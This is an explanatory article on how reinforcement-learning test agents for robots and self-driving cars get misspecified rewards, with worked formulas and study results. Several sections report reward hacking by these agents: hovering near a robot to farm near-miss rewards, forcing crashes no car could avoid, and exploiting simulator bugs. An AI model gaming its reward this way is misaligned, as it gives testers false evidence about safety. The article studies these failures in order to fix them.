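# Mitigating reward misspecification in reinforcement-learning-based robot testing: methods and evidence

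## How a learning agent tests a robot, and how its reward goes wrong

Reinforcement-learning-based testing searches for safety failures in a robot or self-driving car before it works around people. Engineers connect the robot's control software, the *system under test*, to a simulator, then train a second program, the *test agent*, to make that software fail. The test agent controls the conditions the system under test faces, such as a pedestrian, another car, a gust of wind, or noise in a sensor. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The testers try to write this reward so that the test agent scores well by exposing real weaknesses. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between this reward and what the testers want the test agent to find.

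The system under test may also have learned its behaviour from a reward. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two simulated highway-driving controllers that had learned from rewards for driving fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right-hand lane. A separate agent with its own reward drove a neighbouring car and tried to provoke crashes. A good test should reveal bad driving caused by a flaw in the controller's reward, but a flaw in the test agent's reward makes the test itself bad. From here on, "misspecification" always refers to flaws in the test agent's reward, and the system under test stays fixed.

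### Why random tests miss rare failures

The simplest way to test a robot in simulation is to vary its surroundings at random until something goes wrong. This works when failures are common. But testing often happens late in a system's development, when failures have become extremely rare, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that random search can then be inefficient or even intractable. A failure is also usually a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences multiplies at every step. If a collision requires a pedestrian to make one particular choice out of five at each of ten steps, random choices will produce it about once in ten million attempts. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problem of self-driving cars to the same combination of rare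 events and an environment in which very many things can vary.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) compared random sampling with a learning search on a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft converge. They gave both methods the same computing time on 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. A failure meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learning search found more failures as computing time increased, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried. In a separate run with 2,000 iterations per encounter, the learning search found a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters. For the other 82, the researchers could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or none existed.

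### The testing loop

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) studied a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor while a worker walks nearby. The robot's controller is the system under test, and the test agent moves the simulated worker.

At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, which includes details such as the positions and movements of the worker and the robot. It responds with an *action*, here a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate for the worker. The simulator moves the worker, the robot's controller reacts, and the agent receives the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. An *episode* is one complete run, which ends when the robot reaches its destination, when the kind of collision the testers are looking for occurs,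 or after 30 simulated seconds. Over thousands of episodes, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward.

What the algorithm maximises is the expected total over the episode, usually with a discount on later rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} r_k\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Testers define the reward for each step, but the agent optimises the sum, so a reward that looks sensible at every step can still favour a strange episode.

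### The safety specification and the risk score

Testers need a *safety specification*, a rule that sorts simulated outcomes into safe and unsafe. In the factory simulation, Huck and colleagues called any collision unsafe, except when the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since neither shows a fault in the robot.

An agent learns very little from that verdict alone. Until it causes its first collision, it gets the same verdict whether the worker stayed across the hall or passed within a hand's breadth of the robot. Testers therefore add a *risk score*, which rises as the situation becomes more dangerous, and build the reward from it. For collisions, the score is usually based on the miss distance, which is the closest the two parties come to each other. Corso and colleagues require that, over a whole run, the score cross a fixed threshold exactly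 when the run violates the specification. A reward that adds up the score step by step can break this condition.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every step the worker spends within a metre of the moving robot, and 50 points for a collision, which ends the episode. The agent earns 70 points if the worker stays close for 20 steps and then collides, but 100 if the worker hovers for 100 steps without touching the robot. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the difference to roughly 59 against 63. Under the specification, the first run is unsafe and the second is safe, yet the reward ranks the second higher with or without discounting. A competent learning algorithm will therefore converge on hovering, which produces a long *near miss*, a dangerous approach that does not end in a collision.

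This sort of misspecification is a mismatch between the specification and the score. The specification can also fail to capture what the testers want, for instance by counting every collision no matter who caused it. A reward that follows such a specification exactly can still lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X, searches for the most likely sequence of actions that ends in a system failure. It needs a probability model of the surroundings that describes, for example, how pedestrians typically walk, how pilots typically fly, or how much noise a sensor typically produces. Likelihood matters because a tester can nearly always reach some failure, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it.

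*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) gives a clean statement of the reward, which has three cases:

$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure}\\ -\alpha-\beta\, d(s) & \text{if the episode ends without a failure}\\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

The term $d(s)$ measures how far the final state was from a failure, $p(a)$ is the probability of the agent's action under the model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large positive numbers that the testers choose.

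A failure earns a reward of zero, the highest possible, because the other two cases give penalties (the logarithm of a probability never exceeds zero).

When an episode ends without a failure, the agent receives a large fixed penalty plus a further penalty that grows with distance. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk and set the reward for such an episode to −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The penalty is 15,000 for finishing five metres away and 11,000 for finishing one metre away. This difference leads the agent to move the pedestrian towards the car early in training, before it has caused any collisions. Because the distance counts only at the end of the episode, the agent gains nothing extra by keeping the pedestrian near the car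 until then.

At all other steps, the agent loses more points the less likely its action is. An action with probability 0.5 loses about 0.7 points, and one with probability 0.01 loses about 4.6. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so without discounting the total ranks failures by how likely they are. Instead of the probability, Koren and colleagues used a measure of how far each action was from the expected one, relative to normal variation. In their model, the expected action was for pedestrians to hold their course, so a sharp turn into the road brought a large penalty.

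In the three crosswalk scenarios, the collisions that the deep reinforcement learning agent settled on incurred total penalties of 62, 1.7 and 52 points. Finding no collision incurs a penalty of at least 10,000, so the agent scores better with even a rather improbable collision than with none, and likelihood matters only in choosing among collisions.

The sign of the per-step term is worth checking before implementing this reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the term as $-g(a)$ and recommends a $g(a)$ proportional to the log-probability of the action. As written, this would reward unlikely actions, but the researchers' explanation makes clear that they intend to penalize them.

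Even with the right sign, the term that rewards likely actions can misdirect the search. Until the agent finds its first failure, every episode ends in the large penalty, and choosing likelier actions is an easy way to improve the score. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that an agent may then learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure. The distance term exists partly to prevent this, but for some systems testers have no good measure of distance to failure.

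### Four ways the test agent goes wrong

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the reward and the testers' intentions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the environment contains a bug or lacks a rule, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The distinction still helps testers decide whether to start by rewriting the reward or repairing the simulation.

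When a testing agent keeps collecting reward for near misses, the fault lies in how the reward is designed. In the factory simulation of Huck and colleagues, the simulated worker repeatedly stepped in front of the robot, triggered its safety stop, and stepped away so that the robot would start again. The remedy is to design the reward so that the total for near misses cannot exceed the reward for a collision.

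Rewarding the test agent for any collision encourages it to force crashes that the system under test could not have avoided. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, the pedestrian was to blame, and the car's designers could not learn from the collision what to improve. Testers can define failure more narrowly and reward only events that meet the definition. They can also impose *action constraints*, limits on what the test agent may do, so that a simulated pedestrian cannot sprint or swerve in ways no real pedestrian would.

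An agent may also keep finding the same kind of failure. Once it has found one that earns a high reward, it gains little by looking for another, and Huck and colleagues noticed that their agent often rediscovered similar collisions. In adaptive stress testing, this follows from the aim, because once the agent has found a failure, it puts all further effort into finding a likelier one. Testers who want a range of failures have to encourage variety, for instance by adding a *diversity bonus*, which is extra reward for a failure unlike those already found, or by varying the starting conditions.

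The agent can also earn reward by exploiting faults in the simulator. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test agent that learned to walk through a wall because the wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. That bug is worth finding in a game test, because the game is the product. In robot testing, such a fault usually needs to be fixed in the simulator rather than the robot. Testers can screen for these cases by replaying each failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) accepts a failure of a driver-assistance system as valid only if it appears in all three of the simulators used.

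Human reviewers can catch any of these problems afterwards if they review the episodes themselves as well as the failure count. Testers also need to measure results with and without a remedy to learn whether it worked.

### What a bad reward costs

A misspecified reward can also waste computing time. The stop-and-restart behaviour in the factory simulation completely stalled some runs, and to continue, Huck and colleagues had to add a rule that ended such episodes early.

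False alarms take up engineers' time. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined simulated collisions from STRIVE, an earlier generator of dangerous traffic scenes. When they replaced the car under test with a model of a careful and competent driver, the model avoided only 7.3% of the crashes. An engineer picking collisions at random would have to study about fourteen, on average, to find one the car should have avoided. The true share of avoidable crashes may be higher, because the researchers were presenting a rival generator and their model driver could brake but not steer. Even if the share were several times higher, most of the collisions would be useless as evidence about the car.

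Missed hazards are worse, because nothing draws attention to them. In simulated highway tests by Humeniuk and colleagues, a learning agent that received the same reward for every collision found fewer *valid failures*, meaning failures that met the testers' stated conditions, than a genetic algorithm. The learning agent should have had the advantage, because the genetic algorithm fixed its whole sequence of manoeuvres in advance and could not react to the car under test. The researchers think the agent likely did worse because its reward did not direct it towards valid failures. Corso and colleagues describe one common standard by which a system is called safe if an adequate search of the possible disturbances finds no failure. An agent that uses its whole testing budget on near misses also finds no failure, and testers who see only the final count may mistake that for safety.

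## Deciding which failures count, and rewarding only those

To keep a test agent from producing unavoidable crashes, testers have to define a valid failure in terms a program can check. They can define it by fault, meaning that the system under test broke a rule of good driving, or by avoidability, meaning that a competent driver in its place would have prevented the crash. These definitions can give different results, because a car can be free of fault in a crash it could easily have avoided.

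### An illustration: a person steps into the road

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a person steps into its path. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m before the brakes act and another 10² / (2 × 7) ≈ 7.1 m while braking, so it needs about 12.1 m to stop.

A car that can only brake will hit the person if they step out 8 m ahead, but can stop with almost 3 m to spare if they step out 15 m ahead. A collision in the second case suggests that the car detected the person late or braked too gently. A test agent that earns the same reward for both crashes will favour the one at 8 m, because it happens with every car that relies on its brakes.

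"Unavoidable" here means that this driver, who cannot steer, could not have avoided the crash. The car's behaviour can still affect the impact speed. In the 8 m crash, a car that brakes as described hits the person at about 7.6 m/s, while a car that ignores the person hits them at 10 m/s.

### Rules about how each party behaved

The simplest criterion is a list of exclusions. In their factory tests, Huck and colleagues ignored collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied a longer list to simulated traffic, excluding any scene that broke road rules or physical limits, or in which more than one vehicle hit the car under test. With the road rules and physical limits in force, 92.4% of the attacks succeeded against a car that replayed a recorded drive.

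Exclusions like these remove absurd crashes, but the remaining crashes can still be useless. A car that replays a recording cannot brake in response to another vehicle, so hitting it does not test its judgement. Wang and colleagues also use "attribution" to mean identifying which of the surrounding vehicles caused the conflict, which does not establish whether the car under test could have escaped.

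*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses, which testers use to judge who was at fault in a collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied part of it to a simulated car at a crosswalk. When one road user follows another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

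$$d=\left[v_1\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_1+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_1$ is the speed of the follower, $v_2$ is the speed of the one in front, and $\rho$ is the response time. The follower may accelerate by at most $a$ during the response time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the one in front can brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The bracket with the plus sign turns negative results into zero. For a stationary person, with the illustration's speed and delay and the accelerations that Corso and colleagues chose (0.98 m/s² for $a$ and 6.86 m/s² for $b_{\min}$), the safe distance is 13.1 m. This is more than 12.1 m mainly because RSS allows for the car speeding up before it reacts.

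A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short, and each party's duty depends on which distance became too short last. If the person is already in the lane when the car comes within the safe forward distance, the car must brake. If the car is already that close when the person steps in from the side, it only has to stop any sideways movement towards the person. In the illustration, the car is at fault if it hits the person who stepped out at 15 m, but not if it hits the person who stepped out at 8 m.

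These rules can count a car as behaving properly even if it did nothing to avoid a crash. In one of the simulated crashes, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car, and the car counted as behaving properly because it was not moving sideways. The car had slowed down, but it would have met the same rule at full speed.

Humeniuk and colleagues wrote their rules for highway driving in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for conditions on how measurements change over time. After each crash, a program checks whether the car controlled by the test agent did any of three things beforehand:

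- cut in ahead of the tested car at less than a safe distance
- braked ahead of it at less than a safe distance
- accelerated while behind it in the same lane

If it did, the crash is invalid. The rules cover four of the 24 critical highway scenarios in the international standard ISO 34502. In all four, the other car starts the manoeuvre.

The safe distance in these rules assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s², that the tested car reacts in 0.2 seconds, and that 5 m must always remain between them. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m, which they cover in 0.4 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, it would be almost 24 m. The researchers expect an automated driver to react within 0.2 seconds, and this short reaction time lets many close cut-ins count as fair tests.

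Checks of this kind need only the recording of the crash, so they are easy to compute and to include in a reward. But they examine what the other road user did, not whether the tested car could have avoided the crash.

### Checking whether the crash was avoidable

Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for any path that would have avoided a crash. Their program starts shortly before the crash and works out every position the car could reach in the next half-second, given its limits on steering and acceleration. It discards positions that are off the road or overlap another vehicle, then repeats the process until just after the time of the crash. Any sequence of positions that remains is a safe path. If none remains, the program starts again half a second earlier.

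In 630 simulated highway runs, one or two nearby vehicles steered towards the car under test, following a fixed rule rather than a learned policy. The runs produced 208 crashes. An ideal driver who acted about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of them.

The search gives that driver advance knowledge of where every other vehicle will go. In the illustration, the person steps out 8 m ahead of the car, which hits them 0.8 seconds later if it doesn't brake. Two seconds before impact, the car is 20 m away and the person is still on the kerb. A safe path exists at that moment, but only a driver who foresaw the step would take it. The search also holds the other vehicles to their recorded movements however the car responds. Ghodsi and colleagues built a version that lets the others react, but found it needed too much storage and scaled poorly.

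Unlike a yes-or-no rule, the path search measures how hard a crash was to avoid. A crash where the car had thousands of safe paths, some requiring no steering or braking, is much stronger evidence against the car than a crash where it had only one, with little room for error.

Another approach is to replay a crash with the tested car driven differently, to see whether the crash could have been avoided. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) did this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, using a simulated intersection where the surrounding vehicles had learned to drive normally rather than to cause crashes. After each crash, they restarted the simulation from two seconds earlier and let the other vehicles respond to changes in how the tested car drove. They first tried 100 alternative settings of the tested planner's parameters.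 If none of those prevented the crash, they gave control of the car to a separate policy trained to avoid collisions.

In the crossing scene, 15,000 runs with a varied set of drivers produced 235 crashes. New settings prevented 102 of them, the substitute policy prevented another 53, and neither prevented the remaining 80. In some of those 80, a vehicle left its course and drove straight at the tested car, and a tester would want to filter out such crashes.

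When changing the settings prevents the crash, engineers also learn what to fix. In one case, the tested car braked behind a vehicle that had stopped at a corner, then accelerated into it because the tested car's field of attention was too narrow. A wider field should have prevented the crash, though it might cause problems elsewhere.

A crash that happens in both attempts may still have been avoidable, since a better substitute driver might have escaped it. The simulated car had a top speed of only 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it could stop from top speed in exactly the two seconds it was given. Two seconds is rarely enough to stop at ordinary road speeds. Nishiyama and colleagues also advise against using the method on near misses, where the tested car may have done the right thing, such as giving way to a vehicle that turned without slowing.

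### Replay against a careful and competent driver

Xiao and colleagues took their substitute driver from regulation. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and engineers have turned that standard into several computer models. In CARS, their scenario generator, the researchers keep the other car's trajectory exactly as it was and replace only the tested car's response. A crash is an *attributable failure* when

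$$C(\text{tested car})=1\quad\text{and}\quad C(\text{reference driver})=0$$

where $C$ is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't.

Their main reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, builds up braking gradually, and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². It follows the tested car's path and can change only its speed. It brakes only if the other car is ahead, slower, and moving sideways towards it.

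The researchers used city-driving data to compare CARS with two earlier generators, SafeSim and STRIVE, and with Bezier-CAT, a rule-based method that steers a vehicle to intercept the tested car.

| Generator | Share of crashes attributable | Attributable crashes | Of these, crashes with no physically implausible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 362 | 352 |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13 | 0 |
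| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 121 | 0 |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 30 | 3 |

The last column applies a strict test, in which a single time step over the limits on acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) or sideways force disqualifies the crash. If up to a tenth of the time steps may exceed the limits, 8 of SafeSim's 13 crashes pass. SafeSim's share is also very uncertain because it rests on about 29 crashes, and the data are compatible with values from roughly 28% to 62%.

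The top row does not show that rewarding attribution works, because the reward that Xiao and colleagues list, in both the main paper and its supplement, has no term for attribution. They describe the training as optimising for attributable collisions, but the agent earns points for closing in on the tested car, approaching it from the side and hitting it, and loses points for taking time. The researchers use the reference driver afterwards, to sort the crashes.

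The high share must therefore come from something else. In one comparison, they replaced the part of the agent that represents several possible movements at once with a simpler version that represents only one. The attributable share fell to 45.2%, although that figure rests on only about 62 crashes. How the agent generates movement therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when the agent is rewarded for any collision.

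The verdicts also depend on which reference driver the tester chooses. A Japanese model of the careful and competent driver would have avoided 79.7% of the CARS crashes, and a driver following RSS would have avoided 97.1%. All three drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none of them would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the tested car failed depends on which model the tester chooses.

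Under the main reference driver, the attributable share dropped from 76.4% on highways to 57.5% on roundabouts. The researchers link the drop to the drivers' inability to steer, which leaves them fewer ways to avoid vehicles approaching from the side. Some roundabout crashes that look unavoidable may therefore be avoidable by steering. Xiao and colleagues call 88.7% a lower bound on the avoidable share for the same reason. If this driver can avoid a crash by braking, at least one driver can. The bound applies to a replay in which the other car cannot adapt. A test agent still controlling that car might have responded to the braking and caused a crash anyway.

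### Putting the criterion into the reward

Corso and colleagues did change what the agent is paid for. They modified the reward of adaptive stress testing so that a crash counts only if the car behaved improperly under RSS for more than a set fraction of the run. With $f$ as the fraction of time steps with improper behaviour, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a crash and } f>f_{\text{crit}}\\ -\alpha-\beta f & \text{if the run ends in any other way}\\ -M(a) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

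The term $M(a)$ measures how unusual the agent's action is. A crash in which the car behaved properly now brings a large penalty, as does a run without a crash.

The middle line uses $f$ instead of the distance between car and pedestrian, on the assumption that a car that misbehaves for longer is more likely to crash. As printed, however, the penalty grows as the car misbehaves more. With $\alpha$ at 10,000 and $\beta$ at 1,000, a run with no improper behaviour scores −10,000, and one with 30% improper behaviour scores −10,300. Until the agent finds its first valid crash, this would teach it to minimise the car's improper behaviour. Replacing $f$ with $1-f$ would match the stated intention.

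To test the idea, the researchers trained one agent with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS reward. Each controlled a single pedestrian and the noise in the car's sensors. They sampled 1,000 action sequences from each agent and kept those that ended in a collision. In the most common type of crash with the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run.

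In the example from the RSS agent, sensor noise causes the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Engineers can learn more from this than from a pedestrian walking into the side of a car, if real sensors produce such noise. The rules assign fault based only on how the car moved, so they don't distinguish a weak controller from one that received impossible measurements. The evidence is also thin, with one training run per reward and one simple simulated car.

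(In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues rewarded crashes for differing from one another, but they did not combine that with the fault rule.)

The highway experiments of Humeniuk and colleagues are larger. Their agent drives one car on a two-lane road and chooses among five actions: change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. At each step, it earns

$$\frac{d_{\text{safe}}-d}{d_{\text{safe}}}$$

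when its distance $d$ from the tested car is less than the safe distance. A valid crash adds 30 points. An invalid crash costs a fifth of the shortfall in metres, so cutting in 5 m too close loses 1 point. The penalty is mild, but an agent that causes an invalid crash also gives up the 30 points.

The researchers gave each method 4,000 test runs and repeated every experiment at least ten times on each of two driving controllers. They counted valid failures after removing near-duplicates. The genetic algorithm, which used fixed sequences of manoeuvres, beat both random actions and the older learning agent that earned the same reward for every crash.

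Rewarding only valid crashes reversed that result. The agent with the new reward found more valid failures than the genetic algorithm on both controllers, with a medium to large effect size. The ability to react seems to help once the reward targets valid crashes. However, the two learning agents came from different research groups and may have differed in more than their rewards, so the new reward may not fully explain the reversal.

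The same study also reports a larger gain, 60% to 70% more valid failures, which comes from searching the starting conditions rather than from the validity-aware reward. Humeniuk and colleagues trained an agent with that reward for 3,000 of the 4,000 runs, then used the other 1,000 to replay its successful manoeuvres from new starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds chosen by a genetic algorithm. The baseline was the same kind of agent, with the same reward, trained for all 4,000 runs. In a more detailed comparison on the second controller, the gain was about 78%, and training the agent while searching the starting conditions at the same time brought no significant improvement.

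### Scoring with the training rule

Both studies measured success with the same rule they used in the reward. Corso and colleagues rewarded and then measured improper behaviour under RSS. Humeniuk and colleagues counted valid failures with the three rules that decided the 30-point bonus, while the older learning agent in their comparison had never trained on those rules. The results show that the agents learned what they were rewarded for, but if the rule is wrong, both the agent's behaviour and its score will be wrong.

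Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated their rules on 50 hand-labelled scenarios and later watched recordings of representative failures. They saw the tested car change lanes into a neighbouring vehicle and fail to brake behind a slowing one, which were clearly its own mistakes. But they reviewed only crashes that the rules had accepted, so the review could not reveal real hazards that the rules had rejected.

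*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) provides a comparison from outside reinforcement learning. One language model writes traffic scenarios with two other vehicles around the tested car, and a stronger model gives it new directions when progress stalls. The instructions specify avoidable collisions, and the models can see from the record of earlier runs which collisions were avoidable. The score uses the same definition of avoidable, so this study is circular in the same way.

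A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 m of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The researchers call these thresholds heuristic and did not take them from a validated standard. They compared their system with PAFOT, which uses a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. The table gives the average share of avoidable collisions over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

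| Generator | Tested car at 60 mph | Tested car at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% ± 18.2 | 80.3% ± 8.3 |
| PAFOT | 30.9% ± 5.9 | 30.8% ± 6.0 |
| ChatScene | 23.6% ± 3.5 | 78.7% ± 1.7 |

Teach-to-Crash has the highest average at both speeds, but its results at 60 mph vary widely from run to run, and at 48 mph it is less than two points ahead of ChatScene. Ghazal and colleagues did not test the system without the request for avoidable collisions, so the request's contribution is unknown.

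For two of the generators, slowing the tested car by a fifth changed the shares far more than switching from one generator to the other did. The definition of an avoidable crash may partly explain this. Under its formula, the car needs about 57 m to stop from 60 mph but covers only 54 m in two seconds. At 48 mph, it needs 37 m and covers 43 m. If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and there is no room to the side, the crash is therefore unavoidable at 60 mph and avoidable at 48 mph, whichever generator produced it. PAFOT's share hardly changed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

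A less circular design would train the agent on a rule that is quick to compute and score it with a reference driver not used in training. CARS comes close because it uses three reference drivers, none of which appear in the listed reward. Testers should also report the number of attributable failures alongside the share, because a generator that causes only two crashes, both attributable, has a share of 100% but has found very little.

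### How much the chosen numbers decide

Every criterion that uses a stopping distance needs a reaction time and a braking strength, and researchers choose very different values. The table below applies the values from four studies to the car in the illustration, which is travelling at 10 m/s, and gives the verdict on each of the two crashes based on stopping distance alone. Some of the values were meant for conflicts between cars, so the table shows how much the verdict depends on the values chosen, rather than how each team would judge a pedestrian crash.

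| Source of the values | Reaction time | Braking | Added margin | Distance needed | Person at 8 m | Person at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | 0 s | 6.86 m/s² | none | 7.3 m | avoidable | avoidable |
| Ghazal and colleagues | 0 s | 6.5 m/s² | 1.5 m | 9.2 m | unavoidable | avoidable |
| The illustration | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | none | 12.1 m | unavoidable | avoidable |
| Xiao and colleagues | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | none | 15.8 m | unavoidable | unavoidable |
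| Humeniuk and colleagues | 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 5 m | 17.0 m | unavoidable | unavoidable |

Two of the five sets of values would excuse the crash at 15 m, even though it looked like a clear failure of the car. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay, and they warn industrial users to choose such parameters with care. It is safest to use the tested system's measured reaction time and braking, then check whether the verdict changes with somewhat higher and lower values. Crashes that remain attributable to the system across all these values deserve attention first.

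### Hazards that a strict rule discards

Drivers sometimes cut in too closely and pedestrians step out without looking, and a self-driving car has to cope with much of this. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers and argue that a driving system should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others. If it can't handle a tolerable mistake, the fault is in the system. They add that nobody knows how to fully define the conditions a system must handle, so the line between tolerable and intolerable behaviour may stay vague.

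A rule based only on the other party's conduct can discard failures that should count. The highway rules of Humeniuk and colleagues, for example, require a car cutting in to leave a 10 m gap when both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. If the other car cuts in 9 m ahead at that speed, the tested car can stay clear of it without braking. But if the tested car speeds up and causes a crash, the rules discard the crash because the gap was 1 m too short. As written, they also discard a crash when the unsafe cut-in happened much earlier in the run and both cars had since recovered.

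Replaying the crash with a reference driver handles these cases better because it tests whether the close cut-in made the crash unavoidable. This takes an extra simulation for each crash, which is little computation compared with training. It still misses cases where the tested car fails to brake before an unavoidable impact, so testers who care about injuries should also compare the car's impact speed with the reference driver's.

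Testers can keep a strict rule in the reward and still store the crashes it rejects, with the reason for each rejection, so that people can review a sample. Grading the accepted crashes is also useful. Xiao and colleagues sorted their 362 attributable crashes by how hard the reference driver had to brake, and found 129 easy, 207 medium and 26 hard ones. Easy crashes reflect worst on the tested system, because comfortable braking would have prevented them. Testers can also use part of the budget for a second agent with a looser rule, such as one that assumes a shorter reaction time and so accepts closer cut-ins. They can then check with a reference driver whether the additional crashes were avoidable.

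## Writing a reward that near misses cannot inflate

*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards, such as those based on a risk score, to guide learning towards a rare final goal. In robot testing, these rewards typically grow as the robot and the person get closer, so an agent may be able to collect them indefinitely without causing a crash.

### The factory experiment

The factory robot that Huck and colleagues tested relies on ceiling cameras, which track the robot and the worker. Its controller predicts where the worker will go and steers around them. In two of the three versions tested, a laser scanner also stopped the robot when something entered a zone around it. The researchers ran the code of a real controller inside the simulator and scored the danger at each time step as

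$$\text{risk}=\begin{cases}100\left(1+\dfrac{v_H\,v_R}{v_{H,\max}\,v_{R,\max}}\right) & \text{in a collision}\\[2mm] e^{-d} & \text{if the robot is moving and not touching the worker}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the worker and the robot, and $d$ is the distance between them. A collision scores between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds, while a near miss scores at most 1. With $d$ in metres, a near miss scores about 0.22 at 1.5 m and 0.05 at 3 m.

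Huck and colleagues turned this score into a reward in two ways. With the *accumulated reward*, the agent received the current score at every step, so its total was the sum over the episode. With the *maximum reward*, it received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest score from the episode.

They trained agents on both rewards with the learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and compared them with a worker who walked at random. The random worker kept walking into walls, so the researchers blocked those steps to make the comparison fairer. The worker and the robot started on crossing paths, head-on, or with the robot behind the worker. The robot had a scanner zone with a radius of 1.25 m or 2 m, or no scanner. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 episodes each.

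### Why hovering paid

The accumulated reward produced the stop-and-restart loop, in which the worker kept triggering the robot's safety stop. Under the formula, the worker receives more reward for coming closer but none while the robot stands still, so it gains more by letting the robot start again. Delaying the robot also lets the worker keep accumulating reward, because the episode ends when the robot reaches its destination.

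Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a 30-second episode has 600 steps. The worker stays 1.5 m from the robot, the robot moves half the time, and there is no discounting. The near misses then earn

$$300\times e^{-1.5}\approx 67$$

A crash with both parties at half their maximum speed scores 100 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 125, so an agent that could cause this crash every time would earn more by crashing than by hovering. But suppose some attempts fail and earn practically nothing because the robot slips past the worker and finishes its trip. Trying for the crash then earns more on average than hovering only if it succeeds more than 67/125, or about 54%, of the time. An agent early in training succeeds far less often, so hovering is its best option, and while it hovers it gets no practice at causing crashes.

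If the worker can stay within about 0.9 m of the moving robot, hovering earns more than a certain crash. The length of the time step matters just as much, because the agent earns the near-miss reward at every step but the crash reward only once. With steps of 0.1 seconds, hovering earns 33 points and the break-even success rate falls to 27%. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the danger is the same, but hovering earns 167 points, more than a certain crash.

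Discounting is an unreliable fix. With 0.05-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, hovering is worth about 11 points at the start of the episode. A crash is worth 46 points if it happens after 5 seconds, but only 6 if it happens after 15. The agent would therefore hover and ignore any failure that takes long to set up.

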